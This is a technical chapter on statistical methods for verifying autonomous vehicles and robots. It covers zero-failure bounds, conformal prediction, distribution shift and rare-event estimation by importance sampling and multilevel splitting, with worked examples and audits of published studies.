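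A common rule is to stop when coverage grows too slowly. Corso and colleagues describe measuring growth as the increase in coverage per added test, which works even if unreachable states keep coverage far below 100%. Cui and colleagues require several conditions before stopping. Over a recent window of tests, coverage must have grown very little, with few or no new kinds of valid failure. The uncertainty about the failure probability must also be small, simulator errors must be rare, and no required category can be empty. The tester chooses all the thresholds.

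These rules can end a campaign too early. A search stuck in one region adds no coverage and finds no new kinds of failure, so it meets the first two conditions. Calculating growth from the spread tests alone is safer. The window also needs to be long enough for rare failures to appear. A kind of failure that occurs in 3% of random tests has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a window of 100.

Any of the following is a reason to continue testing or to change the method:

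- The lowest score was still falling near the end of the budget.
- Runs with different random seeds ended at very different lowest scores, or one method found a failure that another missed.
- The steepest slope between tests keeps increasing as the tests get closer together.
- A new input shape immediately led to lower scores or filled empty categories.
- An "if … then" requirement passed mostly because its condition never came true.
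- Several kinds of failure have appeared exactly once. The number of such kinds divided by the number of random tests estimates the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. Six in 3,000 tests means about one new kind per 500 further tests.

If the budget runs out while some of these signs remain, the team should state in the safety case that testing stopped for lack of budget and list those signs. The team can then pay for more simulations or restrict the vehicle to conditions that the tests covered better.

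## What a set of passed tests proves

If a system passes 3,000 random tests, a tester can use a short calculation to find an upper limit on its failure probability, without a Lipschitz constant or any knowledge of the system's internals. The limit is valid only if the tester chose the tests correctly.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the unknown probability that a run fails when its disturbances come from the operating distribution, which means that they occur as often in the tests as in real use. If the tests are independent, each one passes with probability 1 − p, and all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If p is greater than some limit e, this probability is less than (1 − e)^N. The tester therefore chooses N so that

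(1 − e)^N ≤ d.

A system that fails more often than e then has at most a probability d of passing every test. If all N tests pass, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − d that the failure probability is at most e. Solving for N gives

N ≥ ln d / ln(1 − e).

For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tests.

| Limit on failure probability | Tests for 95% confidence | Tests for 99% confidence |
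|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more tests, while lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many. At 95% confidence, N is close to 3/e for small e, which gives the earlier rule of 3/q spread tests. The 3,000 passes therefore support a limit of 0.1%. At one test per second, three million tests would take one computer 35 days.

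The 95% describes the test procedure and is not the probability that this particular system is safe. If a laboratory tested 100 systems that each fail in 1% of runs, about five of them would pass all 299 tests.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than 1% of runs takes 299 tests if no failures are allowed, 473 if one is allowed, and 628 if two are. The tester has to choose the number of allowed failures before starting, and can't just run a few more tests after a failure. If the engineers repair the fault that caused it, they have a new system, which needs new tests. A team that starts again after every failure will eventually see 299 passes in a row, even if the system still fails in 1% of runs.

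The limit also applies only to the average over all operating conditions. Suppose a child runs into the road in 0.5% of runs, and the car hits the child every time but never fails otherwise. The car would still have a 22% chance of passing 299 random tests, and it would be true that it fails in at most 1% of runs. If a particular situation matters, testers need to run 299 tests of that situation alone.

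### Tests that cannot go into the formula

The formula assumes that every test has the same probability p of failing, whatever happened in the tests before it. A search program breaks this assumption because it uses earlier results to choose the next input, and its inputs don't follow the operating distribution.

The error can be large. In ten trials on the gap requirement in the 2026 competition, ForeSee ran a total of 15,000 simulations without finding a violation. If those were independent random tests, the formula would give a failure probability of at most 0.02%. But random inputs violated the same requirement in roughly 8% of simulations, about 400 times that bound.

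A search that finds no failure is stronger evidence than passed random tests only if its score leads it towards failures, and here the score apparently didn't. How much evidence such a search provides depends on the unknown system, so no general formula can include it.

Tests can also be dependent without any search. Five minutes of driving at ten images a second gives 3,000 images, but they all show the same street in the same light, so they are closer to one test than to 3,000. Halton sequences and other evenly spaced points aren't independent either, because each point's position depends on the others. Scenarios that the engineers used during development have a similar problem. If the engineers kept adjusting the car until it passed a stored set of 299 scenarios, the final 299 passes were certain in advance.

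Independent tests can still come from too narrow a distribution. Sakano and colleagues ran their racing-game driver 100 times on one track, with the same goal and static surroundings. The runs differed only because the driver chooses its actions partly at random. If all 100 had met a requirement, we could conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability was at most 3%, but only for that track in those surroundings. The study deliberately does not address how to choose tests for coverage or rare events.

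### The lowest score as a bound

The zero-failure bound treats a near miss and a comfortable pass alike. The scenario approach also uses the tests' scores, which distinguish the two. It is named after scenario optimisation, which solves a problem with infinitely many constraints by sampling some of them at random. In *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) apply this approach to robustness scores. They assume that the scores of the N tests and any new run are independent draws from the same distribution, which can have any shape.

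Let q be the score that a new run falls below with probability e. The lowest of the N observed scores is above q only if all N are, which has probability (1 − e)^N. If N is large enough to make this at most d, then with confidence 1 − d the lowest observed score is no higher than q, and a new run has at most a probability e of scoring below that lowest score.

The number of tests is the same as before, so if the lowest score in 299 runs is 6, we can be 95% confident that at least 99% of new runs will score 6 or more. The method also works if some runs fail. If the lowest score is −2, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of new runs will score below −2.

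Akella and colleagues tried this on a simulation of the Robotarium, a laboratory of small wheeled robots at Georgia Tech. Three robots had 30 seconds to get within 0.1 metres of their goals while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. The lowest score in 500 random runs was 0.0103. With e = 2.75%, (1 − e)^500 is less than one in a million, so the team could be 99.9999% confident that at least 97.25% of new runs would score at least 0.0103. In 20,000 further runs, only 0.13% scored lower.

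The team repeated the procedure 50 times, and the bound held every time. In at least one repetition the lowest score was −2.26, so the robots sometimes fail, even though the first 500 runs all passed. Anyone who reuses the study should also correct its scoring formula. As printed, it requires the robots to be near their goals at all times and apart at some moment, but the text says they must be apart at all times and near their goals at some moment.

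With six robots instead of three, 500 runs were still enough because the number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. The earlier covering calculation needed ten billion tests for ten parameters, but it rules out failure for every input. The scenario approach's guarantee may not hold for up to a share e of runs.

Scenario theory can also show how much tuning a controller on its test runs weakens the evidence from those runs. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) derives a bound for convex problems, in which every local optimum is a global one. If an optimiser sets k parameters so that all N sampled runs meet a constraint, the average probability that a new run violates it is at most k/(N + 1). With 299 runs, this is 0.33% for one parameter and 3.3% for ten. A follow-up with almost the same title, *Bridging Conformal Prediction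 and Scenario Optimization* (2026), covers design methods that discard some awkward samples, each of which must count as an exception. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and the network has far more parameters than there are tests, so this formula can't replace fresh tests.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction reaches a similar bound by ranking the scores. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend it for autonomous systems because it is simple and works with any learned component. The method assumes only that the N test scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. Independent runs from the same distribution meet this condition.

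If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. It is therefore the lowest with probability 1/(N + 1), and it falls below the k-th lowest test score with probability k/(N + 1). With 99 tests, for example, it falls below the fifth-lowest test score with probability 5/100, or 5%.

Suppose the five lowest of 99 scores are 0.4, 1.1, 1.3, 1.9 and 2.2. The same data then support several claims:

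| Bound for a new run | Probability of a lower score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, the lowest score | at most 3% | 95% |
| 1.1, the second lowest | at most 5% | 95% |
| 2.2, the fifth lowest | 5% on average | none |

The last row is the ordinary conformal guarantee. Its 5% is an average over possible test campaigns, including some in which the tester is lucky and sets the bound too high. The first two rows account for that possibility.

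The difference matters most with few tests. The ranking argument needs only 19 runs to support a 5% claim, because a new run has a 1/20 chance of being the lowest of 20. The zero-failure bound needs 59 runs at 95% confidence. But after 19 runs, there is a 38% chance that the true probability of a lower score is above 5%, and a 14% chance that it is above 10%. A regulator who sees only one campaign should ask for the bound with a confidence level.

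O'Sullivan and colleagues show that the two approaches match exactly. If the tester uses the (r + 1)-th lowest of N scores as the bound, then the confidence that a new run scores lower with probability at most e is

1 − Σ C(N, i) eⁱ(1 − e)^(N − i), summed from i = 0 to r,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With r = 0 this is the zero-failure bound again. Lindemann and colleagues also give a simpler formula based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. It is much less efficient. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, it needs more than 600 runs before it gives any bound at all, while the exact formula needs 59.

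The ranking argument works for any number that a run produces, not just its score. For example, a monitor in a moving car can predict the current trip's score from the part already driven. If the tester has recorded the errors of such predictions on earlier trips, conformal prediction gives a bound that the next error will exceed with probability at most 5%. The monitor subtracts this bound from the predicted score and warns the driver if the result is negative.

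### When the road differs from the tests

All of these methods assume that new runs follow the same distribution as the tests. This assumption matters especially for learned controllers, which, as Manganaris and colleagues note, often generalise poorly to unfamiliar situations.

One remedy is to add a limit on how much the test distribution differs from the road distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. If this distance is at most v and the failure probability in the tests is at most e, the failure probability on the road is at most e + v. To claim a failure probability of at most 5% on the road when v is 3%, a tester has to show at most 2% in the tests, which takes 149 passes instead of 59. If v is 5% or more, no number of tests can support the claim. A claim of one in a million would require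 v to be below one in a million.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, apply this idea to monitors that predict STL scores. In their example, an F-16 must stay above 60 feet, and a neural network predicts the last five time steps of each run. They recorded prediction errors in 2,000 runs with a noise level of 3 feet, then raised the noise to 3.5 feet. The distance between the two error distributions was at most 0.142. To keep an 80% guarantee, their method sets the error bound at roughly the 94th percentile of the recorded errors instead of the 80th. Over 50 repetitions, only this adjusted bound achieved the guaranteed 80%.

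The team chose both noise levels, but a tester has to find v for a real road. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that its exact value is often unknown and that users may have to treat it as a setting. Measuring v on the finished vehicle saves little real-world testing. If an event happens in 3% of real runs and never in the simulator, v is at least 3%, and a tester needs 99 real runs for a 95% chance of seeing that event once. If the car passes all 99, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence, without using the simulator, that it fails in at most 3% of real runs.

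Less work is needed if only the disturbances differ, because the distribution of scores can't shift by more than the distribution of the disturbances that cause them. A team could therefore film a crossing to measure how people walk, calculate the shift in disturbances, and reuse that figure for every new version of the software. This does not cover errors in the simulator itself.

Another remedy is to weight each test. If it rains in 1% of the tests but 10% of real trips, each rainy run counts ten times and each dry run counts slightly less than once. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates such weights from a small amount of deployment data and uses them in a conformal bound on STL scores. The method assumes that the system behaves the same way in the rain on the road as in the tests, and that the tests include every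 condition found on the road. Weighting also adds no information about rain. If only ten of 1,000 tests were rainy and all ten passed, the failure rate in rain could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses widened bounds to protect a learned controller while it runs. A monitor predicts the next part of the trajectory, adds an error margin enlarged to allow for a moderate shift, and calculates the lowest score of any trajectory within that margin. If that score is negative, a safety override takes control. The override may act unnecessarily when the margin is wide, and the guarantee no longer holds if the shift is larger than assumed.

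### A 95% claim for a Segway

Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, combine a search in simulation with measurements of a real Segway, which balances on two wheels and drives itself around obstacles on a five-by-five grid. It heads for one goal cell and switches to another at some time in the first ten seconds. A configuration consists of the two goals and the switching time. The Segway must never tilt by 0.7 radians (40 degrees) or more, so a run's score is 0.7 minus the largest tilt.

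The study's theorem has three conditions:

- In every configuration, the real trajectory stays within a distance ε of the simulated one throughout the run, with probability at least 1 − λ.
- The score has Lipschitz constant L with respect to that distance.
- The lowest simulated score over all configurations, h*, is at least Lε.

If all three hold, the real system meets the requirement in every configuration with probability at least 1 − λ.

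The theorem can be proved by considering any one configuration, whose simulated score is at least h*. With probability at least 1 − λ, the real trajectory is within ε of the simulated one, so the real score is lower by at most Lε. It is therefore at least h* − Lε, which is not negative. The printed proof compares the worst simulated configuration with the worst real one, which would require the simulator to be accurate in all configurations at once. The theorem doesn't need that stronger condition, because it makes a claim about each configuration separately.

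To estimate ε, the team compared 300 pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, with the same start, goals and obstacles within each pair. They concluded that the error stays within 0.125 with probability 95%. They then used 300 iterations of Bayesian optimisation to find the lowest simulated score. The search settled at 0.225 after about 125 iterations, for a Segway that turns from cell (4,5) to cell (1,2) after 4.885 seconds. With L = 1, the third condition holds because 0.225 is more than 0.125. The team concluded that the Segway is safe with probability at least 95% in every configuration. Seven runs of the real Segway in the worst configuration all stayed within the predicted range.

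### Auditing the claim

The theorem is sound, so the claim depends on whether the experiment meets its conditions.

The team assumed that 0.225 is the true minimum, but the optimiser is only guaranteed to converge in the long run, and a search that has stopped improving may be stuck. The 300 simulations covered fewer than half of the 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of goal cells. The theorem still applies if the true minimum is as low as 0.125, but the data don't rule out a lower value. The 300 simulations also can't be used in the zero-failure formula, because the optimiser chose them.

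The 95% for the simulator error is an estimate with no confidence level. If 285 of the 300 errors were within 0.125, the true share within that value could be as low as about 92% at 95% confidence. Under the exact formula above, the team could fix this without new data by using the ninth-largest error as ε instead of the sixteenth-largest. The theorem would still apply if that error was no more than 0.225. If all 300 errors were below 0.225, the zero-failure bound would support 99%.

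That repair works only for an average over the configurations in the 300 pairs, but the theorem requires the simulator to be accurate in every configuration. The study treats the error as a random quantity with one distribution. If the simulator were always badly wrong for 5% of configurations and accurate for the rest, the data would look much the same, but the Segway might fall every time in those 5%. The error may well be largest in sharp turns, where the Segway also tilts most. The team would need at least 59 pairs in the worst configuration, all with errors below 0.225, to support the 95% figure there.

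The seven hardware runs add little. A system that fails 35% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing seven tests in a row, so the runs alone can't rule out a failure rate of up to 35%. They also provide no direct evidence about other configurations.

There is also a problem with the printed distance. The study defines the size of the difference between two states as

α₁x₁² + … + α₇x₇²,

where x₃ is the difference in tilt, α₃ is 1 and the other weights are one millionth. This is a sum of squares. If the figure of 0.125 was measured this way, the tilt error could be as large as √0.125, or 0.35 radians. That is more than the margin of 0.225, and the argument would fail.

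The printed formula is most likely missing a square root. The paper calls the expression a norm and states that the score has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to it, and both are true only with the root. For example, a change of 0.1 in tilt changes the score by up to 0.1, but changes the sum of squares by only 0.01. The caption of the error histogram also describes the values as an upper bound on the angular deviation. This fits the expression with the root, which is never smaller than the difference in tilt. Without the root, a difference of 0.35 would appear as 0.125. This is good evidence of a mistake in the text, but it does not show what the team's program calculated. Recomputing the errors from the 300 recorded pairs would show whether the program took the root.

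A claim about the average trip would be easier to defend than one about every configuration, because it needs no assumption about a global minimum. Suppose the team simulated 299 configurations chosen at random and found a lowest score of at least 0.125. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 1% of configurations would score below that minimum. Suppose also that, with 95% confidence, real and simulated runs in random configurations differed by more than 0.125 at most 5% of the time. The Segway would then fail in at most 6% of trips to random goals, with at least 90% confidence.

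### The authors' later work

Akella and Ames moved from Bayesian optimisation to random sampling, which does not require finding a global minimum. In *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems* (2022), they verified the Robotarium simulator this way, but found counterexamples when they applied the same method to the real robots. A correct bound on failures in simulation may therefore not hold for the hardware.

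Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) supplied the missing confidence level in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*. In each test, they put a robot in a random state, gave it a random command, and measured how far its movement differed from the model's prediction. The largest of 600 differences on the Robotarium was 0.198. By the zero-failure formula, there is 95% confidence that a new difference will stay within this value with probability at least 99.5%. For a four-legged robot, they took 100 measurements, which support a probability of at least 97% at the same confidence.

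They then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the simulation and tested controllers in it. The lowest score in 300 runs was a lower bound on the scores of at least 99% of new runs, again at 95% confidence. On hardware, the chosen controllers passed 40 random tests on the Robotarium and ten on the four-legged robot. The hardware tests alone bound the failure rates at 7% and 26%, respectively, at the same confidence level.

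The new error bound covers only one time step, whereas the Segway study covered whole runs. If a run lasts 200 steps and each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the bound, only 37% of runs stay within it throughout. To guarantee a 95% chance that a whole run stays within the bound, without assuming independence, the team would need to limit the chance of exceeding it to 0.025% per step, which takes about 12,000 measurements.

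The simulated disturbances may also be too mild. The team drew them independently at each step, so they tend to cancel out, but a real fault such as a worn wheel pushes the robot the same way at every step. Over 100 steps, a constant error of one centimetre adds up to a metre, while random errors of up to one centimetre in either direction typically add up to about six centimetres.

The team tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot before settling on one. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, but the chance that at least one of ten such controllers passes is about 40%. Testing each of the ten on 528 runs would bring that chance back down to 5%. The team instead ran the final controllers in 20,000 further random scenarios, which confirmed the bound in simulation.

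## Estimating the probability of rare failures

A limit such as "at most one failure in 1,000 runs" is far too loose for a car that has to compete with human drivers. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun et al., 2023) gives the average US driver's probability of crashing as about 1.9 in a million per mile. To compare a car with that figure, a tester has to estimate a very small probability.

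### Why plain random testing fails

The plain estimate of P_fail is the share of N random runs that fail. Its relative error, which is the standard error divided by P_fail, is about √((1 − P_fail)/(N × P_fail)). A relative error of ε therefore takes about

N = 1/(P_fail × ε²)

runs. For a one-in-a-million failure and a relative error of 10%, that is 100 million runs, of which about 100 fail. At one run per second, they take more than three years. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule in another form: a probability of 10⁻ʳ takes 10ʳ⁺² samples.

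Under the zero-failure bound, three million passes without a failure are enough to support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure probability. But a car that fails exactly once per million runs on average has a 95% chance of failing at least once in three million runs, and an estimate based on three failures has a relative error of almost 60%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the tests and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution, q, under which failures are frequent. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing, so

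P_fail = ∫ 1{x fails} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{x fails} (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx.

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from q, which the tester can estimate as

P_fail ≈ (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) 1{xᵢ fails}, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

The weight w is how likely a run is in operation (under p) divided by how likely it is in the tests (under q). The estimate is correct on average if every failing run that can occur in operation can also occur in the tests.

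Suppose a car measures its distance to a pedestrian with an error x, in units of the sensor's standard deviation, and x follows a standard normal distribution. The car hits the pedestrian if x is 4.75 or more, because it then places the pedestrian much too far away. This has a probability of one in a million. The tester instead draws x from a normal distribution centred at 4.75, so about half of the runs fail. The weight is

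w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 11.28),

so a failure at x = 4.75 counts as 13 millionths of a failure, and one at x = 6 as 0.03 millionths. With this sampler, about 540 runs give a relative error of 10%, instead of 100 million.

The best possible sampler draws only failing runs, in proportion to their probability under p. Every weight then equals P_fail, so the estimate is exact, as O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. Building this sampler requires knowing P_fail, so practical methods try to approximate the sampler instead.

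Long runs make this harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for all its disturbances. The crosswalk scene of Koren and colleagues uses 600 disturbance values for one pedestrian. If each value were normally distributed and the sampler shifted its mean by only a fifth of a standard deviation, the weights would typically vary by a factor of more than 100 in either direction, and a few runs would dominate the average.

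### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a good sampler by trial and error. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with any centre, and adjusts the parameters as follows:

1. Start with a sampler equal or close to p.
2. Draw some runs and compute their robustness scores.
3. Set a temporary threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, often between 1% and 20%, scores below it. If the threshold would be negative, use zero.
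4. Fit the sampler to the runs below the threshold, weighting each by p(x)/q(x).
5. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.
6. Draw fresh runs from the final sampler and compute the weighted estimate.

The tester needs the temporary thresholds because the first rounds usually contain no failures. In the pedestrian example, the score is 4.75 − x. If the tester keeps the lowest 10% of scores and adjusts only the centre of the distribution, the centre moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, then 4.8. In the fourth round, about half of the runs fail.

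The result depends on the chosen family of distributions. A single normal distribution can't match two separate groups of failures, and a family with many parameters needs more runs to fit.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a family of distributions. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones by setting levels for the score, each lower than the last, and estimating the probability of reaching each level from the one before. Corso and colleagues describe a version that chooses the levels as it goes:

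1. Draw N runs from p and sort them by score.
2. Set the level so that 10% of the runs score below it, but never set it below zero.
3. Record the share of runs below the level.
4. Delete the other runs and copy the survivors until there are N runs again.
5. Move each copy by a random walk. Change its disturbances slightly and simulate the result. If the new score is still below the level, accept the change with probability p(new)/p(old), or always if the new run is more likely. Otherwise keep the old run.
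6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, then multiply all the recorded shares.

Without the random walk, the copies would be identical and would add no information. In the pedestrian example, the levels are:

| Level | Score below | Share of runs from the previous level | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 2.42 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
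| 4 | 1.03 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 in a million |

If the runs at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be about 6 × 9/N, or 54/N. A relative error of 10% would then take 5,400 runs per level and 32,400 in total, about 3,000 times fewer than plain testing. In practice, the copies resemble each other, so each needs several steps of the random walk. With ten steps per copy, the total is about 275,000 simulations, still more than 300 times fewer than plain testing.

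Both methods need a score that falls gradually on the way to a failure. If the score is flat, as it was for the first-gear rule, the levels don't separate dangerous runs from harmless ones.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

Suppose the same car also fails if x is −4.29 or less. It then estimates that the pedestrian is much closer than they are and brakes at full force, and the vehicle behind hits it. The probability of this is 9 in a million, so the true failure probability is 10 in a million.

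A sampler centred at 4.75 has less than a one in 10¹⁹ chance of producing a rear-end collision in each run. The tester's 540 runs therefore give an estimate of one in a million, which is ten times too low. The reported relative error of 10% does not reflect this underestimate.

The method is still correct on average. A run that landed in the missed region would have a weight of at least 56 trillion and make the estimate far too high. Over an enormous number of test campaigns, these rare overestimates would offset the usual underestimates, but practically every real campaign gives the low figure.

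Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. They consider a normally distributed variable that causes failure in either tail, and a sampler centred on one tail. With any realistic number of runs, the estimate settles at the probability of that tail alone, and the error calculated from the data stays small.

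The cross-entropy method can end up with this sampler. The gap to the vehicle behind stays wide until the car brakes at full force, so it does not affect the score in ordinary runs. In the first round, the runs with the lowest scores all have positive errors, so the sampler moves away from the rear-end collisions. Multilevel splitting deletes the runs with negative errors in its first round, and its random walk cannot return to them in small steps because the runs in between score above the level.

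### Diagnostics and certificates

A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², calculated over the failing runs. A low value means that a few runs dominate the estimate. In the example it is a healthy 85, but it would be the same if the rear-end collisions did not exist. No statistic calculated from the 540 runs can reveal a region that none of them visited, so the tester needs runs from somewhere else:

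- **Plain runs.** About 333,000 runs drawn from p have a 95% chance of hitting a region with a probability of 9 in a million. If M plain runs contain no failure outside the known region, the zero-failure bound limits the remaining probability to about 3/M.
- **A mixed sampler.** If the sampler draws one run in ten from p, no weight can exceed ten, so a hit in an unknown region no longer produces an absurd estimate. Finding the region still takes more than three million runs in total.
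- **A wider distribution.** If the tester triples the standard deviation of x, 8% of runs land among the rear-end collisions, and 38 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing one. This works well for a few disturbances. With hundreds, most runs become unrealistic.
- **Earlier versions of the system.** Corso and colleagues describe using versions from earlier in a network's training, which fail more easily but in related ways. Their failures suggest where to test the final version.

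Repeating the whole procedure from different starting points also helps detect missed regions. If two repetitions give estimates that differ by much more than their reported errors, at least one has missed something, but repetitions that agree may all have missed the same region.

Arief and colleagues propose a stronger remedy, Deep-PrAE, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate:

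1. Collect passing and failing runs with any method, and train a neural network to separate them.
2. Adjust the network's threshold until every input it labels safe is no more extreme than some input that passed a test.
3. Find the most likely points in each part of the region labelled unsafe, and sample around all of them.
4. Use the weights to estimate the probability of the whole unsafe region.

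The method assumes that making a disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a pass. In the pedestrian example, suppose the lowest error that has passed a test is −3. The method then counts every error below −3 as unsafe, which puts the bound above 1,350 in a million. If a test at −4 also passes, this contribution to the bound falls to about 32 in a million. Missing tests can therefore make the bound too high, but not too low.

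The assumption is plausible for some disturbances, such as how hard the car ahead brakes, but it is often false for vision networks. In tests by Dreossi and colleagues, moving a car away from the middle of the road often turned a failure into a pass.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* proposes an estimator with a finite-sample guarantee, meaning a bound on the error that holds with a stated confidence after a given number of runs. Such a guarantee needs some control over the weights, because no useful bound is possible without further assumptions when a single unseen run could have a weight of 56 trillion.

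### Accelerated driving tests

O'Kelly and colleagues applied the cross-entropy method to a simulated two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. The car under test drove among five others, whose behaviour came from neural networks trained to imitate recorded drivers. The sampler could change the other cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the network that drove them. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per million, with standard errors, for a car that did not use a camera:

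| Threshold (seconds) | 1.3 million plain runs | 100,000 weighted runs | 100,000 plain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12 ± 3 | 20 ± 9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The weighted runs gave more precise estimates than the same number of plain runs at the rarer thresholds, but not at 0.20 seconds. This comparison excludes the 500,000 simulations used to train the sampler. With 600,000 plain runs, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of the weighted estimate.

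Training took fewer runs for a second car, which drove by camera. After 20,000 training runs, 50,000 weighted runs gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 dangerous runs per million at the rarest threshold, while 50,000 plain runs gave 113 ± 46. For this car, the method needed fewer runs than plain sampling for the same precision, even with training included.

Across the two cars, the weighted estimate was below the best plain estimate at seven of eight thresholds, and at two of those it was lower by about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so the results are not independent and may be due to chance. But the same pattern could also appear if the sampler had partly missed a region of failures. The sampler had also learned starting conditions with half the variance of the original distribution, which makes it more likely to miss failures elsewhere.

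Feng and colleagues reduced the amount of testing needed much further by changing very little of each run. The surrounding vehicles drive as they do in recorded traffic, except that a neural network raises the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. At every other moment the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the weights don't become extreme even on long drives. The network learns only from moments when a crash is possible, which excluded 99.78% of time steps in the basic experiment.

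That experiment covered 400 metres of two-lane motorway. Plain testing needed 190 million runs to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while testing with the trained traffic needed 91,000 on average. These figures exclude training. The same trained traffic also worked for a second driving system, so a team can reuse it to test many versions of its software.

The team also ran about 234 million plain simulations, which gave a crash rate of 0.158 per million. The weighted results agreed with the plain ones, within the precision of the tests, for every type of crash. This comparison is the best available check for missed regions, but few teams can run that many simulations.

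In one failed variant, the network being trained also chose its own training runs. Crashes became more frequent, which looked like progress, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. The team corrected this by collecting the training data with a fixed policy.

They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks with virtual traffic around it. The estimates took 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while plain testing would have needed more than 20 million on each to reach the same precision. Nobody can drive that many runs on a track, so the study could not directly check whether the trained traffic produced every important type of crash. The study varied only the traffic and the road layout, so the crash rates do not cover causes such as heavy rain.

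### Modelling the border between pass and fail

Some systems give only a pass or a fail, without a score. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, by Robert Moss and colleagues, uses a Gaussian process to predict the probability of failure at every untested input. Each round adds three tests:

- One where the model is most uncertain, to look for new failure regions.
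- One near the predicted border between passing and failing, to locate it more precisely.
- One drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to p, to refine the part that matters most.

The method at first favours inputs that are likely under p, but this preference fades so that it eventually explores the whole test space. For a system without randomness, it estimates P_fail by adding up the probabilities of the points the model labels as failures on a fine grid.

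Moss and colleagues used a flight simulator to test a neural network that detects runways in camera images, varying the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 simulated images, but the estimated probability of a miss in operation was 0.58%. The estimate settled after just over 400 images. Plain testing would need about 17,000 images to estimate this probability with a relative error of 10%.

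Another experiment measured what each type of test contributes. The failures lay in two separate squares, one less likely than the other, and each version of the method had 90 tests:

| Tests used | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Border only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure region only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

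The version that found the most failures gave a much worse estimate than the version that only explored. A high failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a method estimates a probability.

The grid limits the method to a few inputs. With 500 values per input, two inputs take 250,000 predictions and four take more than 60 billion. Moss and colleagues suggest other samplers for larger problems. The model's errors also affect the estimate, because it is computed from predictions rather than from weighted runs of the real system.

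### Diffusion-based samplers

Many recent samplers use diffusion models, which turn random noise step by step into samples that resemble their training data. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) introduced DiFS, which draws disturbances from a diffusion model, simulates them, keeps those with the lowest scores and retrains the model on these. More than 66% of its samples caused failures, even in high-dimensional problems with a simulated lander and an F-16. The samples also represented the range of true failures better than those from the cross-entropy method.

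A diffusion model can represent several separate groups of failures, which a single normal distribution cannot. In one of four intersection scenarios in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a diffusion model's coverage of the true failures was far from complete but higher than the cross-entropy method's (0.43 versus 0.24).

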